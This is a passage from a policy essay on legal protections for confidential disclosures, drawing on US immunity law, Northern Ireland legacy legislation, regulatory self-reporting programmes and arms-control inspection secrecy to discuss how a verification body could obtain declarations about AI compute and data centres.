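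In *United States v. North*, the burden of proof was heavier than Marshall had feared. Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff, had helped to sell arms to Iran and divert the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 he testified to Congress under this kind of immunity for six days on national television. The prosecutors had prepared by filing the evidence they already had with the court under seal, and they avoided news reports of what he said. In 1989 a jury convicted him on three counts.

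The federal appeals court in Washington set the convictions aside in 1990. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but some of their witnesses had watched it or read about it. The court held that a witness who refreshes his memory with protected testimony is using it, no matter who exposed him to it. The trial judge would have to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". At the new hearing in September 1991, Robert McFarlane, North's former superior and an important witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and the prosecution dropped the case.

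For someone whose disclosure becomes widely known, then, a strict bar on derivative use can amount to an amnesty. This gives a verification body a reason to keep declarations secret even when they are inadmissible, since the fewer people have seen a declaration, the easier it is for a prosecutor to show that the evidence came from somewhere else. The bar can also be abused. A company that expects investigators to find its data centre next month could describe the site to the body in great detail this week, then claim that everything they find derives from its disclosure. Investigators could lodge dated copies of the evidence they already have, as North's prosecutors did, but these would not help with anything they found later.

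The American rule also covers only American prosecutions. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), a man whom the Justice Department suspected of taking part in Nazi persecution refused to answer questions because he feared prosecution in Lithuania and Israel. The Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not entitle anyone to stay silent. An immunity that matches the Fifth Amendment therefore need not protect against foreign prosecution.

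### Bans on testing

A ban on testing gives stronger protection than rules of evidence, which deal with a fingerprint after a laboratory has found it. If the laboratory never looks for fingerprints, there is no finding to leak, follow up or send to a court abroad.

The 1997 Acts could ban nearly all tests on paramilitary guns because the IICD was going to destroy the guns anyway. Human remains needed a different rule, since a family wants to know whose body it is and a coroner has to establish how the person died. The 1999 legislation therefore allows tests for the purposes of an inquest, namely to find out who the person was and how, when and where they died. Testing the clothing to learn who carried the body would fall outside those purposes.

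A test done for a permitted purpose can still reveal information that the ban was meant to protect. A pathologist may have to remove a bullet to establish the cause of death, and the marks on the bullet might identify the gun. A ban that depends on the purpose of a test therefore also needs a rule of evidence. A similar rule would be needed for an inspector who reads a company's storage drives to confirm that it has deleted a model, because he may see customer data or source code. The ban also protects only the items it covers, so the police could have run any test on a rifle that the IRA never decommissioned, if they had found one.

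### Amnesty

An amnesty bars prosecution for the act, whatever the amount or source of the evidence. It protects the party even if investigators find evidence by other means, a protection that none of the rules on evidence can guarantee. The 1997 amnesty was uncontroversial partly because it covered little beyond possessing and moving the arms.

The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, usually called the Legacy Act, went much further. It created the Independent Commission for Reconciliation and Information Recovery to investigate deaths and serious injuries from the conflict known as the Troubles. Anyone involved, including a murderer, could ask the commission for immunity from prosecution. The commission had to grant it if the applicant's account of their own part in the offence was true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The Act also barred new civil claims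 and halted most of the remaining inquests, so families would have lost their other means of finding out what happened.

The High Court in Belfast ruled in February 2024 that the immunity scheme breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Articles 2 and 3 of the convention protect the right to life and freedom from torture. They also require a state to investigate killings and torture in a way that can lead to punishing those responsible, which the scheme would have prevented. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Advice on the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026) reports that the courts declared several provisions incompatible with the convention. The Court of Appeal also found that some of them breached the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement for Northern Ireland, because they conflicted with a European Union directive on victims' rights. The UK Supreme Court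 heard a further appeal on parts of the case in October 2025 and had not ruled by March 2026.

According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet* on the bill that would replace the Act, the immunity scheme never came into operation, so it offers no evidence of how many people would have come forward. In January 2026 ministers asked MPs to approve an order removing both the scheme and the bar on civil claims (Northern Ireland Office, *Government moves to restore legal rights and remove unlawful immunity provisions*).

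The courts objected to amnesties for killings and torture. That objection would not ordinarily apply to an amnesty for a company that had failed to declare some chips, though it might apply if the company's hidden system had killed people.

### The planned Independent Commission on Information Retrieval

The current British government wants to protect the information instead of the person who gives it. Its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill provides for an Independent Commission on Information Retrieval (ICIR). The British and Irish governments signed a treaty for the ICIR in October 2015. A family could ask the ICIR about a relative's death. The ICIR would then seek out people with information and write the family a private report containing only what it found credible.

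Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025) gives the text as ministers introduced it in October 2025. Under its central provision, clause 73, giving information to the ICIR does not make anyone immune from prosecution, but the information is inadmissible in legal proceedings, as is any evidence obtained directly or indirectly as a result of it. Clause 72 defines legal proceedings as any criminal or civil proceedings, including those before a coroner. The 1997 British Act left civil suits open, but under this bill a bereaved family could not use anything from the ICIR to sue.

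Clause 73 contains an exception for independent sources. If a former IRA member tells the ICIR where a gun used in a murder is buried, and the police find it by following his tip, no court can admit it. If a farmer ploughs up the same gun and calls the police, it is admissible, even though the ICIR already knew where it was. The clause does not specify who has to prove where the evidence came from. *Kastigar* put that burden on the prosecution, and the *North* case collapsed because of it, so how British courts assign the burden may matter a good deal.

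Clause 73, as introduced, has no exception for the defence, unlike the 1997 British Act. A man on trial for murder could not use in court a statement to the ICIR in which somebody else admitted the killing. He would probably never learn of the statement, because the ICIR may not disclose who gave it information or whom that information identifies as responsible.

Several other clauses reinforce the evidence rule. Staff who disclose information about a death without authority commit an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The ICIR has immunity from legal process, and its archives are as inviolable as an embassy's. The IICD could waive its immunities, but clause 81 forbids the ICIR to waive the inviolability of its records about deaths. The ICIR must destroy those records once its work is over. Ministers may then repeal most of the legislation that governs it, but not the rules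 on admissibility, the archives or former staff's duty of secrecy. If they could repeal those rules too, a source who spoke in the first year could lose his protection when the body closed.

The bill treats the ordinary investigators differently. It renames the 2023 commission the Legacy Commission and lets it compel people to give information. Under clause 15, prosecutors may not use compelled material as evidence against the person who supplied it, except in a trial for offences such as distorting evidence. Material a person provides voluntarily has similar protection unless it goes to an officer with police powers, in which case the ordinary rules of evidence apply. People would therefore need to know which commission, and sometimes which official, they are giving information to.

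#### The pilot and the objections to it

The ICIR would begin as a pilot. The government plans one year of preparation and two of operation, according to its reply to MPs in the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *The Government's new approach to addressing the legacy of the past* (2026). Families would have two years to make requests, and the ICIR would have to destroy its information six months after that unless ministers extended the time. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission has advised a longer request period and notes that the Secretary of State would have extensive power to restrict the reports' contents. Under clause 77, the minister would see each draft before the family did and would have 60 days to identify anything that threatened national security or someone's safety. The ICIR would have to remove those passages before giving the family the report.

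On 7 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for more information to justify its decisions on the use of material submitted to the ICIR. In *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support* (2026), the committee welcomes the bill as an improvement on the 2023 Act but calls for secure funding for the bodies it relies on and more independence for the Legacy Commission.

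The committee had reason to ask, because clause 73 prohibits even the Legacy Commission from using what the ICIR learns. The ICIR could therefore know who committed a murder while the Legacy Commission investigated it without that knowledge. The bill partly addresses this by regulating the order in which the two bodies act. The ICIR must refuse a family's request if human rights law still requires an investigation of the death, or if the Legacy Commission is conducting a criminal investigation. If a criminal investigation begins later, the ICIR must hold back its report until the findings are out. But these rules cover only requests and reports. The ICIR may receive information about any death within its remit, even if no family has asked, and that information is protected as soon as it arrives. Its general duty not to prejudice likely legal proceedings might require it to turn some informants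 away, though the bill does not say so explicitly.

#### The bill's progress

The House of Commons passed the bill on 20 October 2026 by 330 votes to 178. The Irish Times reported that the government had proposed more than 150 amendments the week before, so the final clauses may differ from those of 2025. Under one change, the attorney general decides whether serious prosecutions related to the Troubles should go ahead.

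The House of Lords debated the bill on 2 December, the date announced in the Northern Ireland Office's *Bill to deliver truth for victims and better protections for veterans* (2026). Lord Caine, a former Conservative minister, had tabled an amendment calling for a public consultation in Northern Ireland before the next stage. The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principles, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026). It still needs detailed scrutiny in the Lords, and LondonLovesBusiness' *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat* gives 29 April 2027 as the deadline to complete every stage.

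The ICIR also needs an Irish law, because a British statute cannot make information inadmissible in Irish courts. The two governments intend their laws to take effect together. Sherlock reported in *Irish Government should oppose aspects of UK Troubles Bill, committee says* that in November the Irish proposals had only completed the scrutiny that comes before a formal bill. Nobody can yet give the ICIR information under these protections.

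### Why companies need a statute

The people who might talk to the ICIR are individuals, who can usually refuse to incriminate themselves, but a company in the United States cannot. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment's protection does not extend to corporations. It reasoned that a corporation owes its existence and powers to the state, which may therefore inspect how it has used them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the court required a man who owned and ran two companies to hand over their records, even if doing so might incriminate him. The prosecution could not tell the jury that he had produced the records, but it could use them against him. English law does allow companies to claim this protection, with many statutory exceptions.

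This weakens a company's bargaining position. American prosecutors give witnesses the immunity in *Kastigar* because they cannot otherwise make them testify, but they can subpoena a company's records without offering anything in return. Unless a legislature protects it, the company has to rely on contracts and promises, which bind only the people who make them.

The telecommunications company Qwest relied on such contracts. While federal agencies were investigating it, Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages of documents that it could have withheld as confidential legal material. The agencies agreed in writing to restrict further disclosure. Shareholders who were suing Qwest demanded the same documents, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled for them because Qwest had given up its right to withhold the documents from anyone else when it showed them to the government.

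Even a statute may be too narrow. American companies have to answer questions from the Census Bureau, and the law forbade the bureau to pass on their answers or use them for anything but statistics. The St. Regis Paper Company kept copies of its census reports, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demanded them. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the statute restricted only what the government did with the reports it received, so it did not cover copies in the company's own files. Congress amended the statute the following year, and retained copies are now immune from legal process and may not be used in any judicial or administrative proceeding without the company's consent. That amendment would make a good model for protecting a verification body's declarations, because it applies to the document wherever it is held and covers regulators as well as courts.

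Most statutes of this kind protect companies less completely. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. If a company submits information voluntarily and in good faith, neither agencies nor private litigants may use it directly in a civil suit without written consent. Officials may still use it to investigate and prosecute crimes. The word "directly" also leaves room for derivative use, and the Act does not stop an agency from obtaining the same facts independently.

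The 2002 Act also exempts these submissions from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. A rule of evidence would not block such requests, because a journalist or competitor can use the records without presenting them in court. The Freedom of Information Act has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but a company would have to trust that it covered the whole declaration. The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to an international verification body, but it would apply to any copy of the declaration that reached a federal agency.

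### Uses that each protection bars

The table shows how each protection applies when a state enacts it alone, in its ordinary form. "If named" means the protection covers a use only if the law mentions it.

| Protection | Criminal trial | Civil suit | Regulatory action | Foreign court | Public-records request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of secrecy | No | No | No | No | Only if a separate exemption applies |
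| Statutory duty of secrecy | Only if it also blocks subpoenas | Only if it also blocks subpoenas | Only if it also blocks agencies' demands | No | Usually, for the body's files |
| Immunity of the body and its archives | Body's own files only | Body's own files only | Body's own files only | Only where that state recognises the immunity | Body's own files only |
| Inadmissibility | Yes, but leads are usable | If named | If named | No | No |
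| Bar on derivative use | Yes, including leads | If named | If named | No | No |
| Ban on testing | No test results exist to use | No test results exist to use | No test results exist to use | Same, while the item stays under the ban | No test results exist to request |
| Amnesty | Yes, whatever the evidence | If named | If named | No | No |

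## Whether legal protection makes parties disclose more

Each of these protections takes evidence or remedies away from prosecutors, regulators or injured people, so a legislature needs reason to expect more disclosure in return. Northern Ireland provides little evidence on whether protection has this effect, because no major group there disarmed without it. There is more evidence from aviation, medicine, pollution control, competition law and cybersecurity, though its quality varies.

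The argument for protection has four premises:

- The party holds information that the body cannot get in another way.
- It withholds the information because it fears legal use.
- Protection removes enough of that fear to change its decision.
- What the body learns is worth more than the deterrence lost when violators face lighter consequences.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A body that can count a company's chips from shipping records has less need for the company's declaration, and a company that has never checked its own records may have nothing to disclose.

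### A model of the decision

Like the company with the fifth data centre, a party that has broken a commitment weighs the cost of declaring it against the expected cost of silence. To find how much protection would change its choice, let

- F be the penalty if someone else discovers the breach
- d be the chance of discovery if the party stays silent
- s be the share of F that the party still bears if it discloses
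- K be the cost of leaks to rivals and the public.

Silence costs dF on average, and disclosure costs sF + K. The party therefore discloses if

sF + K < dF, or equivalently s < d − K/F.

Suppose the full penalty (F) is 100 and the harm from leaks (K) is 10. If the chance of detection (d) is 0.3, the share of the penalty that remains after protection (s) has to be below 0.2, so protection must remove more than 80% of the penalty. If d is 0.6, s only has to be below 0.5. If d is 0.1 or less, even complete protection fails, because the harm from leaks is at least as large as the expected penalty for staying silent. Protection therefore works better when the body can also detect hidden sites independently. A body with no other means of finding them must offer the most protection and may still learn nothing.

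A disclosure is most valuable when the body could not have got the information elsewhere, but in that case d is low and the party has the least reason to disclose.

Protection from courts does little for a state that hides a data centre, because the state mainly fears its rivals, and the harm they could do is part of K. Individual officials may still fear prosecution, so protection could matter to them.

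Real parties do not know d exactly, and the company's calculation leaves out the risk to the employee who would have to report the breach.

### Fear of legal use, and other reasons for silence

Aviation is the best-known case of people reporting their own mistakes under protection. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme that offered some immunity from discipline to people who reported. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the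 reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The FAA may not use safety reports filed with NASA in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which the reporting system does not cover. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot meets other conditions, including a clean recent record. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it releases a report.

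The system received roughly 400 reports a month in its early years and about 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. This growth is weak evidence that legal protection increases reporting, because air traffic also grew, electronic forms made reporting easier, and airlines began to forward reports from their own programmes. The move from the FAA to NASA is more informative, because it suggests that people care who receives a report even when they have been promised immunity.

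Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report. A controller may have seen the mistake on radar, so d is high, and the report contains no trade secrets, so K is low. An engineer who made an error in an AI company's compute records might be in a similar position, but a company with a hidden training run would not be.

Much of the harm in hospitals goes unreported for reasons that have little to do with legal risk. The inspector general of the US health department studied harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and estimated in 2012 that hospitals' own incident-reporting systems had captured 14% of it. Administrators said that in most of the missed cases, staff had not recognised the event as something to report. Legal immunity would not have helped with those cases, though clearer definitions of what to report would have.

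To address the fear of lawsuits, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to outside patient safety organisations and makes that material privileged. With narrow exceptions, courts can neither order its disclosure nor admit it as evidence. Patients who sue can still obtain the original medical records. In 2019 the inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation. This participation cannot all be attributed to the privilege, because a separate rule on insurance contracts gave larger hospitals another reason to join.

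Some hospitals were also unsure what the privilege covered. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that it did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. An AI company could lose protection in the same way if it gave a verification body a record that a regulator also required.

### Protection backed by detection

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy in 1995 that is close to the bargain in the model. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The company must come forward before regulators find the violation, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

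In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the model, since enforcement raises a company's estimate of d and immunity lowers s. The study was not an experiment, and facilities that attract enforcement may differ from others in ways that also affect disclosure. Even so, it is the most direct evidence here that both conditions matter to companies.

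In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and more likely to concern reporting or record-keeping. A programme can thus collect many disclosures while serious violations stay hidden. An AI company might likewise report late paperwork but leave out a data centre, so the number of disclosures would be a poor measure of a verification body's success.

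Competition authorities offer more generous protection. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes prosecution or fines, while the others can still be prosecuted or fined. The US Department of Justice strengthened its programme in 1993. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, strengthened its own in 2002 by making full immunity more certain for the first firm to come forward.

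Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, studied the timing of confessions in cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. After the 2002 revision, firms applied for leniency before an investigation at a higher rate. The start of an investigation did not change the application rate in the investigated market, but raised it in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding. A plausible explanation is that the risk of discovery had just risen in those other markets and full immunity was still available there. In the investigated market, a confession may have come too late to bring as much leniency.

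Confessions have since become rarer. Leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the OECD's competition committee. The pandemic explains at most part of the fall, because applications were already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015.

One possible cause of the decline is that authorities came to rely on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves. In a 2017 survey that Lapenta cites, leniency accounted for about half of detected cartel cases in countries such as Canada and Germany, and for 80% in the EU. If firms notice that the authority rarely finds cartels unaided, they have less reason to confess. A verification body that relied on protected declarations and dismissed its inspectors would risk the same decline.

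Civil suits may also have discouraged applicants, since a firm with immunity from fines can still have to compensate its customers. In the model, this raises s. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that the fall in applications sped up in several jurisdictions that had recently introduced such suits. But applications fell just as sharply in the United States, where private suits had been common for much longer, so the suits cannot be the whole explanation. Applications may also have fallen because there were fewer cartels left to confess, not because leniency stopped working. Lapenta thinks this is too optimistic, since some studies suggest that a high and fairly stable share of cartels stays hidden.

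### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government and with each other. It protects them from liability for sharing and from antitrust liability, and it exempts the information from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A company that shares under the Act is usually reporting an attack by someone else rather than a violation of its own. The Act therefore tests legal protection under easier conditions than a verification body would face, and the results are still mixed.

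The government's automated sharing service had 74 non-federal participants in 2016, 252 in 2020, 71 in 2023 and 87 in 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). (CISA in the title is the agency that runs the service, which shares its abbreviation with the Act.) The protections were in force throughout, so they cannot explain why participation rose and then fell. The inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit participants.

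The amount of information shared is also a poor measure. In 2022 the number of indicators fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million after one federal partner left. Participants shared about 1 million in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024, but a single cybersecurity platform supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, which might have shown whether its protections increased sharing. About a month later Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), an opinion article by an executive at a security company, claimed that sharing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, citing preliminary data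 from unnamed industry groups and federal partners. Andersen's statement deserves somewhat more weight, because he wanted Congress to renew the Act and a fall would have helped his case. But he gave no figures, and he credited his agency's reputation for the continued cooperation.

The lapse was a poor test of whether legal protection increases disclosure, because companies had reason to expect retroactive protection. Within weeks, senators introduced a bill to cover information shared during the gap. The renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

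The protections run until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend them through 2035, but as of early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026)). Industry associations say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, depends on the Act (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). The associations' members benefit from the protections, so these statements are evidence of what companies want, but not of how much less they would share without the protections.

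A law that may expire every few months gives a company only a weak incentive to disclose information that a claimant could use years later. The clauses that would preserve protection for the ICIR's sources in Northern Ireland are a better model than the American law's short renewals.

Congress has also tried compulsion, passing a law in 2022 that requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress wanted a more complete picture of attacks. A duty to report adds a penalty for staying silent, but the penalty can be applied only if someone can find out that a company did not report.

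### The loss of deterrence

The usual objection to protection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear less of the resulting loss. The model so far covers a party that has already broken its commitment. A party still deciding whether to do so will weigh the gain against the loss it expects afterwards from silence or disclosure, whichever is smaller. With F at 100, K at 10 and d at 0.3, a violator without protection expects to lose 30. If protection reduces s to 0.15, it can disclose and expect to lose 25. Protection would therefore lead a party that expects to gain 27 from a breach to go ahead when it would otherwise have refrained.

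The protection makes disclosure better than silence by 5, but it also makes a breach cost 5 less. These amounts are always equal in this model, so a legislature can't strengthen the incentive to disclose without weakening deterrence by the same amount, unless it also changes d or F. To lose as little deterrence as possible, it would set s just below 0.2. In practice nobody knows d or K that precisely, so the legislature has to set s lower, and lose more deterrence, to be sure of a disclosure.

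Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm early knowledge prevents. Suppose that without protection ten parties exceed a limit and the body discovers three of them. With protection twelve exceed it, and all twelve disclose. Let H be the harm from a breach that stays hidden and h the harm from one that the body learns about. Protection reduces the total harm if

12h < 7H + 3h, or h < 7H/9, which is about 0.78H.

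For an undeclared data centre, h may be far below H, because inspectors can monitor the site once they know about it. If a company has let copies of a dangerous model's weights escape, disclosure may prevent little of the damage, leaving h close to H. In that case, protection is not worth granting, even if it makes companies disclose everything.

Evidence on deterrence comes mainly from cartels, and it is more encouraging than the model would suggest. Researchers can count only the cartels that authorities discover, so they have to infer the rest. If a leniency programme makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should rise at first, then fall as fewer firms collude. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model with predictions of this kind and tested it on all US indictments and similar charges over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency having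 improved both detection and deterrence.

Later work was less favourable. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) assembled data on 524 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and ran their main analysis on 247 of them. They found that the stronger US policy had no significant effect on the break-up of cartels, although it was somewhat associated with fewer new ones. Steffen Brenner's early study of the EU's 1996 programme did not find that it had made collusion harder. There is no sign in this evidence that leniency encouraged cartels overall, but it does not firmly establish that leniency deterred them.

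Leniency may avoid the moral hazard in cartels because each member knows that another could confess first, so an offer to protect one of them raises d for the rest. A state, or a company that hides a data centre by itself, has no partner who could confess, so the loss of deterrence in the simple model is a better guide for these cases than the results for cartels.

Several restrictions can limit that loss. Aviation regulators give no relief for deliberate violations, and a pilot who made an unintentional mistake was probably not considering the fine. The EPA can recover the money a company saved through a breach, so the company does not keep the profits by disclosing it. A verification body could similarly require a company to give up a model whose training exceeded a limit. Protection can also be restricted to conduct before a fixed date, which cannot encourage new breaches unless parties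 expect another amnesty.

A party might also disclose something small to divert attention from something large. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations. But the companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that most had not been misleading the regulator. These companies had volunteered for a programme with modest stakes. A state or an AI company hiding a strategic advantage would have much more to gain from such a diversion, so a verification body should not inspect a party less just because it has disclosed something.

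Better detection can more than make up for the lost deterrence. If the body raises d from 0.3 to 0.6, it can offer s of 0.45 and still get a disclosure, since the penalty after disclosing is 55 and the expected penalty for concealing is 60. The violator's expected penalty is then 55, compared with 30 under the weaker detection and no protection.

Protecting employees is one way to raise d, the probability that an undeclared site is detected. A company's engineers, and often its suppliers, know about a data centre that it has not declared. Protecting them by law when they talk to the verification body makes the company more likely to be found out, without changing its penalty. This works less well against a state, because an official who reveals a secret site to foreign inspectors usually has to rely for protection on the courts of the government he has exposed.

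## Inspectorates between states: keeping secrets while reporting breaches

A state that admits foreign inspectors fears rival governments more than courts. An inspectorate has to keep the state's secrets, or the state will not let it in. It also has to report violations, and a report can lead to sanctions or even help justify a war.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rival states could often save money by limiting their arms and inspecting each other, yet they rarely agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the military information inspections would reveal. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

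Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let

- λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period
- k be the cost of the attempt
- G be what the arming state gains by succeeding, compared with the collapse of the deal
- S be the benefit of the deal, which it forfeits if the other side finds out
- τ be the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

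A successful attempt reveals itself, so cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

With λ at 0.2, k at 1, G at 60 and S at 20, monitors need a τ of at least about 0.44, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state learns more about its rival's defences as τ rises, and beyond some level it would do better to exploit that knowledge than to honour the deal. If the maximum is 0.6, any τ between about 0.44 and 0.6 works, but if it is 0.3, no level of inspection does, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

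The gap between the two figures depends on what else is near the thing inspectors have to see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could count ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted. The Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, even though Britain had no forbidden weapons to hide. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

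### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year in 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, claiming that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, though the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Thompson's departure indicates that he did not consider this the only reason for Soviet resistance to inspections.

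Khrushchev again offered two or three visits that December, believing that the Americans would accept two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), released the following month, that the only figure his negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten. He would accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying as they travelled, if they could confirm where they were and move freely within the designated area. He also conceded that a tremor might occur next to a sensitive military installation, and hoped that the two sides could work out an arrangement. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits.

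Neither side moved further. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer allow even one inspection. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman repeated that the United States had no intention of spying, and Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

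Khrushchev still agreed to unmanned seismic stations, which record tremors from a fixed location. At the same meeting he proposed posting Western inspectors at railway junctions, airfields and ports in agreed zones to guard against a surprise attack, but he excluded missile bases. Both positions fit Coe and Vaynman's argument, since he was willing to accept monitoring from which the Americans would learn little about his missiles.

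The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground testing continued. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

Espionage was probably only part of the explanation. Daley (2026), who expects the same trade-off to complicate the monitoring of AI chips, notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither side derived its number from seismology. Each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, Harriman came to think that Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty to isolate China, for which a partial ban would be enough. American satellites were also photographing Soviet missile sites by then, so a few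 extra visits a year would have revealed less than Khrushchev feared.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust this body to report cheating, and the inspected state would also have to trust that its rival could not infiltrate the body.

### Secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention

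The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a third party based in The Hague, has verified compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty came into force in 1997. Some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides and inks, so OPCW inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites and have to protect both trade and military secrets.

The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets a state designate what it supplies to the OPCW as confidential. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. If they need plans or photographs only for inspecting one plant, those can be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential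 information even after that.

Even with these rules, the OPCW routinely gives member governments the data they need to be sure that the others are complying, including initial and annual declarations. Each recipient must protect a document according to its classification. A chemical company whose plant appears in a declaration may therefore depend on officials in many countries, including some with their own chemical companies, to keep its information secret.

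A state also cannot use secrecy to suppress evidence of a breach. Under the confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2019), the Director-General must seek a state's written consent before releasing confidential information about it, but the state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. The OPCW's Executive Council, or the conference of all its members, can approve a release without the state's agreement, for example when it refers a case to the UN Security Council. The recipient must have a clear need for the information, and staff first remove confidential details irrelevant to the case.

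Under the policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the motive or the damage. The Director-General must investigate every allegation by a state. He writes a full report for those directly involved and a second version, without the confidential details, for other members that ask. A state dissatisfied with the outcome can take the case to a disputes body, the Confidentiality Commission. In its first report to the OPCW, the commission asked for the Permanent Court of Arbitration to act as its registry, because it thought that using the OPCW's own legal office could look like a conflict of interest in a dispute with the OPCW.

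Companies have weaker remedies. Only states can call in the commission, so a company has to persuade its government to act. The Annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. The Director-General can discipline the person responsible and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can hear the matter, but neither step compensates the company.

#### Managed access

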